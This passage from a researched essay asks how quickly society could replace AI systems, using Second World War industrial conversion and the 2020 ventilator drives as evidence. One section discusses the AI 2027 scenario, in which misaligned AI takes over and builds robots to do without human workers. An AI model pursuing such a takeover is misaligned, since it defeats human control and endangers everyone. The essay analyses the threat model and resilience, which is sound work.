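Mancur Olson's theory assumes that someone can find the next best way of doing a job. Suppose a freight company uses AI both to route its lorries and to plan for disruptions. If it loses the AI, it must first find people who can devise a new way to route the lorries. Hospitals, banks and government departments may be looking for the same people at the same time. The wartime rubber shortage also affected many industries at once, but those industries still had their planners.

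Governments could have the same problem on a larger scale. Germany recovered its bearing production partly because a commissioner could decide which factories got workers and materials. A ministry that relied on AI to track stocks and set priorities would find it harder to make such decisions just when it needed to. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a society may keep its equipment and expertise but lose the ability to mobilise them. *The Law of Stop* recommends that the authority supervising a sector keep its own plan, so that it can act without the systems it may have to order stopped.

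The difference is limited, because officials planned the war economy on paper, which shows that people can do this kind of work without AI. A government could also use an AI system it trusted to help replace one it didn't trust. The difference will matter more as people hand over more of the planning to AI.

### Wartime conversion in takeover scenarios

A hostile AI would also need people to run power stations and maintain its computers until machines could do those jobs. Some forecasters use the wartime record to estimate how long replacing those workers would take.

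The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which misaligned AI takes over by 2030 in one of two endings. In the scenario, AI companies buy car factories and are producing a million robots a month after about a year. The writer Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario, explained how the team reached this estimate in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The fastest conversion they could find was of American car plants to bomber production, which took about three years from the decision to an output of one bomber an hour. Alexander called the process "a comedy of errors" and thought that superintelligent managers might do it three times as fast.

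In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Kokotajlo roughly guessed that the whole economy could be transformed at five times wartime speed. At that rate, the bombers would take about seven months. Kokotajlo argued that the best industrialists build things much faster than ordinary managers, which suggests that people are far from the limit of how fast things can be built. Kokotajlo also mentioned Ukraine, which raised its drone production from a few hundred a year to several million during its war with Russia, though the starting figure was a guess.

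Patel objected that humanoid robots are far more sophisticated than wartime bombers. Alexander replied that the bomber factories were also much less sophisticated than modern car factories. Patel guessed that if superintelligent AI existed in early 2028, it could manage without people in about 2040, while Kokotajlo expected this to take about a year. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* says sceptics expect slower progress because building factories takes time and regulation slows automation. Every speed-up factor here is a guess, since nobody has seen a superintelligent manager run a factory, and multiplying it by a historical figure does not make it much more reliable.

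Optimists infer from this history that people could replace AI quickly, while Kokotajlo infers from it that AI could replace people even more quickly. A replacement effort as slow as the American rubber programme would come too late if AI needed only a year to do without people, but would finish with plenty of time to spare if AI needed a decade.

The wartime example fits Kokotajlo's use of it better in one respect, because converting car plants to make robots would be conversion, whereas replacing AI would be substitution. But conversion relies on existing workers, so AI would need human cooperation throughout the build-up. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to employ millions of people at first, with AI coaching unskilled workers through each step by phone. Those workers could walk out if they understood what they were building. They would be less useful as a replacement for AI, since someone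 who has only ever followed instructions may not be able to run the factory without them.

### What optimists reply

Optimists can accept that heavy dependence on AI would be dangerous and still doubt that society will become that dependent, partly because dependence is uneven. Shelby cites a 2024 survey by British financial regulators in which about three quarters of firms were using AI, but only a small fraction of the uses were fully autonomous. A government that had to withdraw AI could leave most firms to cope on their own and send its experts to the services that had no fallback. This would work if those services were few and officials knew which they were, but Shelby notes that firms' records of their AI use are frequently incomplete because the AI often comes inside products they have bought.

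Firms can also use several suppliers, so that if one company's model turned out to be misaligned, its customers could move to another, perhaps within days if they had designed their software to allow the switch. This may be the optimists' best reply, because it requires neither old skills nor manual work. But suppliers may fail together. British regulators already worry about how many financial firms rely on the same few AI companies, and a firm's three software vendors may all use the same underlying model. The remaining suppliers would also need enough computing capacity to take on all the new customers at once.

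Most functions still have human staff. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people would mostly still be doing their jobs much as they do today when AI becomes superintelligent inside the companies developing it. If he is right, society would still have most of its skills then. But an AI that capable might not need people to depend on it, and it might leave them very little time to use those skills.

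Slower AI progress would give people more time to notice their dependence and prepare fallbacks, but also more time to lose their skills. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. A society on that path could lose its skills over years and then have only days to respond.

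## How American civilian industry was converted in the Second World War

American industry had years to respond to the Second World War. Britain and France began paying for new American aircraft plants before the war reached the United States, and the American government had been adding its own since 1940. People usually date the conversion from the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, which makes the rise in production from 19,433 military aircraft in 1941 to 96,318 in 1944 look more sudden than it was.

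### Preparation from 1938 to 1941

A firm that has never made a weapon cannot easily tell what tools it would need or how long production would take. The army therefore used educational orders, small production contracts that let such firms practise. The War Department had wanted to place these orders since 1927, but Congress did not allow them until June 1938 or provide substantial money until 1939, according to the chapter *Expansion of Aircraft Production* in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The Air Corps, the army's air arm, received none of the money before 1940, and $11 million of its eventual $14.5 million came in 1941. Aircraft makers objected to educational orders for car firms, which they feared as future competitors, and the War Department deferred to them until 1940. Ford, Chrysler and Hudson got theirs, for heavy bombers, in 1941.

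Foreign customers did far more to prepare the industry. Britain and France ordered over 1,500 planes between the spring of 1938 and September 1939. By July 1940 Britain, which had taken over the French orders, was waiting for 8,275. The two governments also paid manufacturers to enlarge their factories, and the British and French orders roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines. The official history estimates that this money brought forward the peak of American production by as much as a year.

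In May 1940, as Germany overran France, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. The industry could then build 15,000 at most. Orders almost stopped that summer because Congress had cut the permitted profit on aircraft from 12% of cost to 8%, and manufacturers refused to sign contracts. They also wanted to write off new plants against tax over five years, instead of the sixteen to twenty that existing law implied. Seven weeks after Congress voted the money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. Congress gave way in October, but many firms and banks still thought the investment too risky. The government provided 89% of the $3.84 billion that went into aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

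Car makers were even more reluctant because they were enjoying their best sales since 1929. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed that they build 500 fighters a day with the half of their capacity that he said was idle. The companies replied that only 10% to 15% of their machine tools could make munitions. That estimate was much too low, as about 66% were doing war work by June 1942. But Reuther's plan was also flawed, because the air forces needed bombers more than fighters, and mass production would have meant freezing designs that were soon out of date.

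No car maker would convert its plants first, also because it would lose its place in the market to rivals that went on selling cars. Officials instead gave the companies new plants and left car production alone until August 1941, when they began to cut it, mainly to save metal. The car industry's munitions in 1941 were worth only a quarter as much as its ordinary cars and trucks, and over half of those munitions were military vehicles and parts, which its factories could make with little change.

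### From the last cars to peak production

After Pearl Harbor, the War Production Board, the new agency in charge of industry, banned the production of passenger cars and light trucks from the end of January 1942. Since every company had to stop, none lost market share to the others. The auto industry finished most of its conversion by June.

Those five months are the best evidence in this case for rapid adaptation. They measure how quickly managers could reassign tools and workers, though, and full production took much longer. The official history gives these averages:

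| Project | Months to full production |
|---|---|
| Building a new aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| Switching a working aircraft plant to another type of plane | 28 |
| Building a new aircraft engine plant | 23 |
| Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | about 23 |
| Expanding a plant already in production | about 21 |

Converting an engine factory saved no time over building one, because making the special machinery took about as long as putting up a new plant. The average assembly plant took 18 months to deliver its first acceptable plane and another 13 to reach full-rate production.

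When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-aircraft plants that the government had authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none would reach full production before 1943. In the first year of the war, aircraft production relied on older plants, which their owners had enlarged with foreign and then American money. Monthly production peaked at 9,113 planes in March 1944, 27 months after Pearl Harbor but 46 months after Roosevelt called for 50,000 a year.

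Design work had also started early. *The Production Record*, the next chapter of the official history, lists when design work began on twelve major combat planes. Engineers had started on all twelve before Pearl Harbor, and on the B-17 bomber as early as 1934. Even the five newest designs took an average of about three years to reach their 500th aircraft.

Between July 1940 and August 1945 the American services accepted 299,293 aircraft, including 97,810 bombers and a few thousand planes from Canadian factories. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*, by Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt, also gives wartime totals of almost 87,000 tanks, some 72,000 naval ships and 4,900 merchant vessels. War production rose from 2% of the country's total output in 1939 to 10% in 1941 and 40% in 1943.

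### How much came from car plants

Car makers assembled few of the aircraft. The eleven leading aircraft companies built 229,554, or 77% of the total. Ford and the Eastern Aircraft Division of General Motors, the only car makers to assemble planes on a large scale, together built 20,240, or about 7%. Their share by weight was slightly larger, just under 9% for 1940 to 1944, because Ford built heavy bombers.

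Car companies contributed much more in other ways. They made over half of all the aircraft engines, as well as wings, fuselage sections and propellers. They also made 80% of the tanks and tank parts and a third of the machine guns, according to *Roosevelt Builds the Arsenal* (Correll, 2013).

But much of what car companies made came from new or previously unused plants rather than converted car plants. Packard built Rolls-Royce engines in an unused Detroit factory. Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet put up new engine plants. Chrysler's Dodge division ran the largest plant that the army air forces sponsored, a new one in Chicago. It cost $173 million and had as much floor space as the country's whole aircraft engine industry had in January 1941.

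The production totals do not divide neatly into converted and new plants, but they can be broken down broadly for airframes (aircraft without their engines and equipment). Between 1940 and 1944, twelve greatly enlarged pre-war aircraft factories produced more than half of the total airframe weight, new assembly plants produced over 35%, and all other plants produced less than 15%.

The official history concludes that the car industry supplied the aircraft programme chiefly with managers and engineers, and to a lesser extent with machinery and buildings. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees at the end of 1938 to over 100,000 five years later, and the time it took to build up competent management was one of the main limits on their growth. The government could pay for a factory much faster than a company could find people to run it. This supports the pessimists'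 claim that the wartime effort depended on skilled people already working in another industry.

### Willow Run

The most famous factory of the conversion, Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run in Michigan, was newly built with government money. In late 1940 the army wanted more B-24 heavy bombers than their designer, Consolidated, could build, so it planned for Ford to make 100 sets of parts a month for the aircraft companies Consolidated and Douglas to assemble elsewhere. In 1941, with construction under way or about to begin, the army raised the target to 150 sets and 200 complete planes a month, and Ford enlarged the plant to match.

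Work inside the Willow Run bomber plant began in November 1941, but the first bomber did not come off the line for ten months, according to a local history published by the Ann Arbor District Library. By then the press had promoted the plant so heavily that people were calling it "Willit Run?"

Ford's methods were part of the trouble. Aircraft makers had been building planes almost by hand, with skilled mechanics adjusting the parts. Ford set up a full assembly line from the start, and shaped parts with hard steel dies where aircraft makers preferred softer metal. Steel dies were more precise and lasted longer, but Ford's approach worked well only if the design stayed the same, because every alteration meant slow and expensive changes to the line. Correll counts 575 major design changes in the first year. The army eventually let its factories build a standard model and sent the finished planes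 to separate centres for modification. By July 1942 twelve of these centres were operating, and at their peak they employed over 45,000 people, so workers still had to do a good deal by hand after the planes left the fast assembly lines.

Ford also had trouble keeping workers. In February 1943 its president, Edsel Ford, told visiting senators that more than 10,000 people had left Willow Run since the previous summer, about half of them for the armed forces. The plant then employed 30,000, as the Northern Advocate reported in *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943). Many of those who stayed lived in crowded and unsanitary conditions because the area had too few homes. Officials planned a permanent town for them, cut it to 2,500 homes in August 1942, and in October settled for temporary housing. The first public dormitories opened in February 1943, fifteen months after work in the plant had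 begun.

Edsel Ford predicted 20 bombers a day by the end of the year. In September 1943 the army's procurement officers lost hope that Ford would meet its schedule and suggested that the government take over management. Their superiors decided against it but put heavy pressure on the company. By the end of December, three years after the original plan, Ford had delivered about 1,315 complete bombers, a fifth of its eventual total.

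Production then rose quickly. Ford had promised a bomber an hour, and accounts differ on when it reached that rate. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a page by The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, gives the date as April 1944, when the plant built 453 planes in 468 hours. Another of the museum's pages, *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*, dates that rate to March or earlier. The official history gives the peak month as August, with only 428 planes. The museum's figure may include sets of parts, or planes that had left the line but were still awaiting army acceptance. Ford seems to have come close to a bomber an hour at some point between March and August 1944.

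These were also working hours, as the plant ran two nine-hour shifts, six days a week. On that schedule, 453 planes came to about 17 a day, still short of Edsel Ford's 20. Averaged over every hour of the month, the plant built one bomber roughly every hour and a half.

Ford therefore took between 39 and 44 months after the December 1940 plan to reach its best rate, somewhat longer than the three years that AI 2027 used as its benchmark.

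By the official count, Willow Run had made 6,791 complete bombers and 1,893 sets of parts when production ended in June 1945. The Henry Ford museum counts one more bomber, which gives the usual total of 8,685. In 1944 the plant produced more airframes by weight than any other plant in the country, and in its best month it produced half as much as the entire German aircraft industry did in its best month. The plant eventually justified the investment, but a country that had needed those bombers in 1942 would not have had them.

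### Slack in 1940

The United States began its build-up with a lot of slack in its economy. Losman and colleagues put unemployment at around 17% at the end of the 1930s and say that the use of industrial capacity was extremely low. Most aircraft factories ran little more than one shift a day.

Most of the unemployed had found work before the largest orders arrived. The economy was close to full employment by the time of Pearl Harbor, according to *Learning by Necessity*, a study of wartime aircraft plants (Ilzetzki, 2023). Yet barely 5% of the country's real defence spending between 1940 and the end of the war had taken place by then (Field, 2025, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*). The unused labour and capacity left by the Depression made it easier to build the first plants and train the first workers, but cannot account for most of what followed.

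After 1941 the extra resources came partly from women and others who had not been in paid work and now took factory jobs. The number of people making aircraft and their parts rose from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. Factories also ran longer hours. Ilzetzki estimates that a typical plant ran for about 35% of the hours in a week before the war, and that the median airframe plant reached 52% by the end of 1942.

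Ending civilian car production also released materials. In 1939 the car industry had used 18% of the country's steel, a third of its lead and half of its rubber. Private motoring was a large reserve of the kind Olson had in mind.

A society that lost its AI systems might also have idle people, particularly if AI had put them out of work. But a factory can add a second shift only if it can find more workers who know the job, and the Americans of 1942 had time to train them.

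### Did industry become more productive?

Economists disagree about whether the conversion made American industry more efficient. The answer affects how much a country would need in reserve to carry out a similar conversion.

The optimistic view is based on learning by doing. Workers and managers get faster as they repeat a task, and economists often describe the improvement with a learning curve. If the first unit takes c₁ hours of labour, the nth takes

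cₙ = c₁n⁻ᵇ,

where b measures how quickly people learn. With b at 0.32, every doubling of total output cuts the labour per unit by about 20%, and the hundredth unit takes less than a quarter of the labour of the first.

Wartime records seem to show the labour needed per unit falling everywhere. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour to build a B-17 in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. At Republic's Long Island plant, the hours for a P-47 fighter fell from 22,200 to 9,100. Shipbuilders were famous for similar gains on the Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel that American yards built by the thousand. One yard assembled a ship in under five days in 1942, partly as a publicity stunt.

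The shipyards gained new equipment as well as experience. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that estimates of the rate of learning depend on whether they account for this equipment, which earlier research had lacked the data to do. Some of the apparent learning was therefore probably the effect of investment. Thompson also found that the yards achieved part of the gain by building worse ships. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), Thompson estimates that the yards lost knowledge much more slowly than earlier studies had reported, and perhaps not at all. This is encouraging, but the yards were in constant production, so it is weak evidence about skills that nobody has used for years.

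Officials gave more orders to the aircraft plants they expected to deliver, so a plant's efficiency may have been a cause of its high output rather than a result. Ilzetzki found that plants with the most accumulated output had often been more productive to begin with.

To get round this, Ilzetzki used changes in military strategy. When commanders wanted more bombers and fewer trainers, orders rose at every bomber plant, whether or not it was well run. Ilzetzki predicted demand for each production line from that month's output at all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft. A 1% rise in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants that were already using their machines or workers most intensively. In what Ilzetzki calls "learning by necessity", managers in these plants did more to change their production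 methods, subcontract work and reduce absenteeism.

Field, whose history of the rubber shortage was similarly unsentimental, reaches a much gloomier conclusion about manufacturing as a whole. Field's measure is total factor productivity, the output that industry gets from a given combination of labour and capital. Its growth is

growth in output − 0.3 × growth in capital − 0.7 × growth in labour.

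By this measure, productivity in American manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944, as Field (2023) reports in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. It had risen by about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941.

A fall of 3.7% a year for three years leaves productivity about 11% lower. Output can still rise sharply if industry uses enough extra labour and capital. If both increase by half, output rises by about a third, since 1.5 × 0.89 is roughly 1.34. American industry did get much more capital, as government-owned plant added about 8% to the private manufacturing capital stock in 1941 and about 50% in 1944.

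Field attributes the decline mainly to the sudden change in what factories made. Companies that were very good at making cars or refrigerators had to learn to make bombers and machine guns. Shortages worsened the decline, because firms hoarded materials and production lines stopped when parts ran out. German attacks and the loss of imports such as rubber also contributed.

This is compatible with falling costs at individual plants. In Field's example of an industry that switches from the B-24 to the larger B-29, costs fall steadily while each model is in production but jump when the new one begins. According to the official history, the average B-24 cost $215,516 by 1945, down from $379,162 at the start of the war, and the average B-29 cost $509,465, down from $893,730 in 1943. Whether the air force was paying more for the same capability depends on how many B-24s a B-29 was worth. If it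 was worth two, the air force was paying about $255,000 for each B-24's worth of bomber, more than the old model cost. If it was worth three, the price was only about $170,000. Nobody can work out the right ratio from sales, because the government was the only customer.

The same difficulty affects Field's own figures. About 40% of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, and Field adjusts its value for inflation using consumer goods prices, for lack of a better measure. Field accepts that the year-to-year wartime estimates are less certain than the comparison between 1941 and 1948, two years when industry was mostly making civilian goods. That comparison shows a smaller fall, of 1.4% a year. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced that there was any decline.

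Evidence from other wars gives Field some support. Output per worker in American manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914, and later research on the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era build-ups found that productivity fell in the first years after military spending rose. *Economics of the Second World War*, the introduction to a symposium on Field's book, suggests that the American experience was probably not unusual.

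Field and Ilzetzki can both be largely right because they measure different things. Ilzetzki follows plants making a particular model of aircraft, mostly after production has started. Field's totals include the losses from abandoning work that people already did well, and from employing thousands at plants like Willow Run before those plants had finished a single plane. The exact size of the overall fall in productivity is uncertain, but it is hard to see how industry could have changed products so abruptly without a substantial loss.

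Ilzetzki's results suggest that a society without much slack can still improve quickly under pressure, since the plants closest to their limits improved the most. If the same were true of office work, clerks who took over from a failed AI system might become much faster within a year. But Field's results suggest that the society would need many extra people and a lot of extra equipment to get through that year, and that skills learned in one job would be of limited use in another.

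Both accounts imply that performance would be worst at first. The United States could tolerate this because its older aircraft plants were already producing and its allies were doing much of the fighting. A hospital that lost its scheduling system would have to rely on beginners immediately.

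## The 2020 effort to build ventilators

Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines took about 23 months in the Second World War. In March 2020, American hospitals feared that within weeks they would run out of ventilators, which push air and oxygen into the lungs of patients who cannot breathe adequately by themselves. General Motors and Ford had made 80,000 ventilators by early September, according to HealthDay's *GM, Ford finish making 80,000 ventilators* (2020). The companies worked very fast, but almost all the machines arrived after the spring emergency that had prompted the orders.

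### The shortage that hospitals feared

American hospitals and clinics had about 160,000 ventilators when the outbreak began, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *COVID-19* (2020). Many were simple devices. *United States Resource Availability for COVID-19* (Halpern and Tan, 2020) cites a 2009 survey that found a similar total, of which only about 62,000 were full-featured. It also reports a projection that 960,000 Americans would need ventilation during the pandemic. Those patients would not all fall ill at once, but each could need a machine for weeks.

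The federal government kept a reserve of medical equipment, the Strategic National Stockpile. Estimates of how many ventilators it held that spring range from 10,000 to about 20,000. Officials had twice tried and failed to build up enough for a pandemic, as Michigan Public's *FEMA Hadn't Ordered Ventilators. Manufacturers Forged Ahead Anyway* reported on 1 April.

### How General Motors and Ford did it

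General Motors could use an existing ventilator design. Its partner, Ventec Life Systems, a small company near Seattle, already sold a machine that combined a ventilator with four other devices, including an oxygen concentrator. Ventec made very few of them, with estimates ranging from a dozen a week to a few hundred a month. Executives of the two firms first spoke on 17 March and met at Ventec's headquarters three days later.

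Each ventilator needed about 700 components, and within days General Motors had its suppliers working on them. ASME's *Automaker Supply Chains Breathe Life into Ventilators* describes a Minneapolis firm that switched from die-cast car parts to pistons for the ventilator's compressor. On its own, Ventec would have had to find hundreds of such firms and persuade them to take small orders, but General Motors already did business with many of them and knew what they could make.

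The company used a closed electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana. Temporary workers put the ventilators together by hand at hundreds of new workstations, so the job had little in common with work on a car assembly line.

Every ventilator had to pass a test before it left the plant, so the engineering firm Velentium had to supply 141 automated test systems in five weeks. Its chief executive, Dan Purvis, told Supply Chain Dive that the plant built "one or two or zero" machines on the first day. The workers had never made a ventilator, and some suppliers had never made the parts. When engineers could not get a part, they looked for a substitute and changed the design. They also dropped Ventec's four extra devices and kept only the ventilator.

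Hospitals in the Chicago area received the first machines in mid-April, a month after the first phone call. The last of the 30,000 followed on 31 August. General Motors (2020) gives the total time as 154 days, counting from 30 March. The total from the first call was 167 days.

Ford worked with General Electric, which licensed a much simpler ventilator from Airon, a Florida firm that was making three a day. The ventilator runs on air pressure instead of electricity. On 30 March the companies promised 50,000 within 100 days, and their federal contract set a deadline of 13 July. According to the Sun Journal, they had made fewer than half by then. Nobody had produced the device on anything like this scale, and the companies had to find new suppliers for about a third of the parts during a worldwide shortage. The government gave them until the end of August, and they finished around then.

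Specialist manufacturers also expanded quickly. Philips raised its output from about 500 ventilators a week before the pandemic to 4,000 a week in July by adding shifts, workers and production lines. The company said this increase would normally have taken one to two years.

Regulators made this easier. On 22 March the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that let manufacturers modify existing ventilators and let hospitals use other breathing devices instead. Two days later the health secretary authorised the emergency use of medical devices, which made it possible to use ventilators that the agency had not yet approved.

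### When the machines arrived

The federal health department (HHS) signed ten ventilator contracts between 30 March and 28 May. RT Magazine lists them at 187,431 ventilators for $2.9 billion. *HHS Did Not Fully Comply With Federal Requirements*, an audit by the department's inspector general, puts the total at about 198,000 for the same money. The difference comes from the Hamilton Medical order, which RT Magazine lists as 14,115 ventilators and Branson, Dichter and colleagues' *The US Strategic National Stockpile Ventilators in Coronavirus Disease 2019* lists as 25,574.

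The department did not give congressional auditors detailed delivery records, so the best figures come from its statements to reporters and from the companies:

| Date in 2020 | New ventilators |
|---|---|
| Mid-April, around the first peak | First 10 from General Motors |
| End of May | More than 41,000 due from all ten contracts |
| Mid-August | 94,352 in the stockpile |
| End of August | Nearly 120,000 in the stockpile, including a few older ones |
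| October | About 140,000 received since the spring |

In August a White House report still expected 191,000 ventilators by the end of September, but by the end of August the government was cancelling much of its order. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Prematurely Cancels Ventilator Contracts with Three Makers* (2020) reported that Philips had delivered 12,300 of its 43,000. Vyaire would now supply at most 4,000 of 22,000, and Hamilton at most 4,518 of 25,574. The cuts removed almost 70,000 machines from the ten contracts and left about 130,000. The October figure is higher, probably because the government had also bought simple ventilators from another firm, Combat Medical. The year-end total was probably not much different.

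Hospitals therefore got through April mostly with existing ventilators. By 12 April federal officials had sent or were shipping 10,888 from their reserves, including 4,400 to New York. Many hospitals in New York City were running at ten times their normal intensive care capacity and discussing how to ration ventilators. Branson and colleagues credit a delivery of 2,500, mostly of an older portable model, with making up the shortfall. Doctors also used the ventilators built into anaesthesia machines.

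A few of the new machines did come in time. General Motors quotes a Chicago patient whose hospital was running out of ventilators when it received one of the first shipments. The company had an interest in telling this story, but the dates are consistent with it.

### What the Defense Production Act added

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American government put its orders ahead of a company's other business, direct materials and factories to particular purposes, and pay firms to expand. President Trump invoked it against General Motors on 27 March, complaining that the company "was wasting time".

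The White House report calls the Act a "forcing function" and presents the Kokomo plant as one of its results. But General Motors and Ventec had been working together for ten days before the order, and some of the hesitation was the government's. Officials had been weighing whether about $1 billion, with several hundred million due in advance, was too much for up to 80,000 ventilators.

The Act was more useful once production was under way. Purvis said it let the team move its orders, shipments and flights ahead of other customers', and that "we never waited in any line". On 2 April the President extended help with supplies to six other ventilator makers. According to GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020), a report by the congressional auditors, nine ventilator contracts eventually had priority. The partnerships with Ford and General Motors, which both had spare capacity at the time, accounted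 for 44% of the ventilators in those contracts.

Priority moves one customer to the front of a queue, and everyone behind waits longer. It works well when a few factories need parts that most other firms can do without for a while, but it would achieve less if most of the economy needed the same thing at once.

Manufacturers had wanted firm orders much sooner. The chief executive of the ventilator maker Zoll pointed out that aircraft companies in the Second World War knew the government would buy their planes. Zoll had a standing contract with the Pentagon that required it to be ready to raise production on request in such an emergency. The Pentagon did not make the request until 26 March. Zoll had already begun a 25-fold increase by then, so the order only changed where some of the ventilators would go. Manufacturers and state governors also asked the government to manage how ventilators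 were distributed, but the President resisted.

Aircraft makers refused to sign contracts in 1940 until Congress improved the terms, but in 2020 several companies spent money on ventilators before they had a contract, and General Motors said it made no profit on them (Michigan Public, 2020). This willingness saved perhaps two or three weeks. But the emergency was obvious, and hospitals everywhere wanted the product. Firms might hesitate longer over an expensive replacement for an AI system that still appeared to work.

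### The British Ventilator Challenge

The British government scaled up production of existing ventilator designs and paid for new designs at the same time, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two approaches. The main source is the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020).

In early March officials thought the National Health Service might need up to 90,000 beds with ventilators. A survey of English hospitals found at most about 7,400 machines. On 16 March the government appealed to industry and received more than 5,000 responses. Experts chose 17 projects to support, and the government promised to cover their reasonable costs whether or not it bought anything.

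It eventually ordered four designs, all based on existing products. The largest order was for about 11,700 of Penlon's modified anaesthesia machines, which a group of car, aerospace and other manufacturers helped to build. Rolls-Royce and GKN Aerospace helped to make a transport ventilator, and another company increased production of two of its own models. Officials believed that five new designs could also have met the standard with more time, but dropped them in May and June because the other machines would be enough.

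New designs were hard to get approved, a process the British regulator said could normally take 18 to 24 months. The requirements also changed as doctors learned more about the disease. The first specification, on 14 March, described a very basic machine that factories could make quickly. By the fourth, on 10 April, the regulator was emphasising more sophisticated features, including support for patients partly breathing by themselves. Teams starting from nothing had to keep up with these changes while still learning how ventilators work. Derek Hill, a professor who advised some of them, told the Science Media Centre (2020) that scaling up existing designs had worked better than having talented but inexperienced teams create new ones.

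The Ventilator Challenge cost about £277 million, of which £113 million went on design work, parts and factory capacity for machines the government never bought. Spending this money was a reasonable way to get ventilators sooner when nobody knew which designs would succeed. Operation Warp Speed took a similar approach to vaccines. The Ventilator Challenge also suggests that a society replacing an AI system in a hurry would do better to use old software kept in working order than to build a new system, even with good programmers.

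Even ventilators built to existing designs came too late for the first peak. In the week of 13 April the health service had about 10,900 mechanical ventilators across the United Kingdom. It already had around 9,100 of these and had borrowed 1,200 from the private sector. The government had bought another 400 abroad or from established suppliers, and the Ventilator Challenge had contributed about 200, or less than 2% of the total. By the end of June the Challenge had built 12,300.

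As far as officials know, no patient went without a ventilator, because far fewer people needed one than officials had feared. Around the peak, 2,938 of the 6,818 ventilator beds operating in English hospitals were empty. As late as 24 March, officials had estimated that England might need 17,500 on 13 April, which was 6,600 more than the whole country had when that day came. If the estimate had been right, the factories would have needed about two more months to make up the difference.

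### Too few patients, and too few staff

American forecasts were also too high. The government ordered about twice as many ventilators as the worst case called for, according to Dan Adelman, a professor of operations management quoted in the Sun Journal. It had distributed 15,057 from the federal stockpile by mid-August. The British government had sent hospitals only about 2,150 of its new machines by mid-September.

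Treatment changed while the factories were getting ready. Doctors found that many patients did well with gentler methods, such as lying on their stomachs or receiving oxygen through the nose. In the spring, planners expected a third of hospital patients with Covid-19 to need a ventilator, but by August they expected less than a quarter to need one. When an order takes five months to fill, manufacturers have to guess what doctors will want by the time it is finished.

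Some of the guesses were poor. Bergin (2020), in *The U.S. has spent billions stockpiling ventilators*, sorted the 140,000 new machines by what they could do. About 15,000 were full intensive care ventilators, and 58,000 were transport models adequate for many severe cases. The other 66,000 or so, including the 50,000 from Ford that made up the largest order, were too basic for the lung failure that caused most Covid-19 deaths, though they could still help people who were less ill. When California asked the stockpile for 500 ventilators in July, it received the Ford model and had to ask again for something more capable.

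More of the right machines would have helped only as long as hospitals had enough trained people to run them. Halpern and Tan cite an estimate that American hospitals could effectively use only 26,000 to 56,000 more ventilators at the height of a pandemic. The main limit was the number of respiratory therapists, the specialists who operate and adjust ventilators. About 48% of acute care hospitals also had no intensivists, the doctors who specialise in intensive care. The government had therefore ordered three and a half to eight times as many machines as hospitals could staff.

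In New York, the shortage of operators meant that staff were too busy to study the manual and training video that came with the ventilators from the stockpile. Branson and colleagues describe doctors and therapists learning to use the machine while treating critically ill patients with it. Its alarms went off so often that staff used up scarce protective clothing going in to adjust it.

General Motors could teach a new worker to assemble part of a ventilator in days, but nobody could train a respiratory therapist that quickly. Many of the jobs that people might have to take back from AI would also take longer than that to learn.

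### Rescue and insurance

The ventilator effort is good evidence about how quickly production can expand. Firms that knew how to organise large-scale manufacturing increased the output of a complicated product many times over in about five months. They started with a proven design, idle buildings, willing suppliers and a transport system that still worked. The effort was also conversion rather than substitution, although some parts were scarce.

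The 2020 effort is much weaker evidence that new machines can arrive in time to save people. A patient who cannot breathe has only minutes to live without help, and the first wave peaked about four weeks after General Motors called Ventec. Hospitals got through those weeks because of old machines, borrowed machines and lower demand. Later purchases also did not always go where the disease was worst. *National Estimates of Increase in US Mechanical Ventilator Supply* (Tsai, Orav and colleagues, 2022) found that American hospitals' own stock of adult ventilators rose from 80,455 to 102,670 in 2020, but that the increase in each state had no clear relation to its number of Covid-19 patients in intensive care. Annual totals could, however, miss machines that moved between hospitals during the year.

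Officials replied that the unused ventilators did not prove a mistake had been made. The White House adviser Peter Navarro said it had been best to have "too many ventilators rather than too few". The health department said it had been preparing for the worst, and the National Audit Office noted that Britain now had spare capacity in case of future need.

This is a fair argument, and a rough calculation supports much of it. American government agencies typically value preventing a death at around $10 million. If p is the chance of a much worse wave and L is the number of extra lives the ventilators would save in it, the $2.9 billion was worth spending when

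p × L × $10 million > $2.9 billion,

or when p × L is more than 290. A one-in-ten chance of saving 2,900 people would have been enough. Given what anyone knew in March 2020, that does not seem far-fetched.

But L depends on whether hospitals could use the machines. Once they had as many as they could staff, more ventilators would have saved few additional lives, so the argument supports a large order better than it supports an order of 198,000. Some of the money might have done more good if spent on training operators.

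The order was also insurance only against later waves. By early December the United States was recording more than 1.1 million new infections a week, but it had no shortage of ventilators, partly because steroids and other treatments had reduced the need for them. If the disease had become harder to treat, the machines would have been ready. To protect patients in April, the government would have had to buy ventilators years earlier and maintain them. Some of the ventilators New York received from the old stockpile arrived with missing hoses or did not work.

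## How Operation Warp Speed produced vaccines within a year

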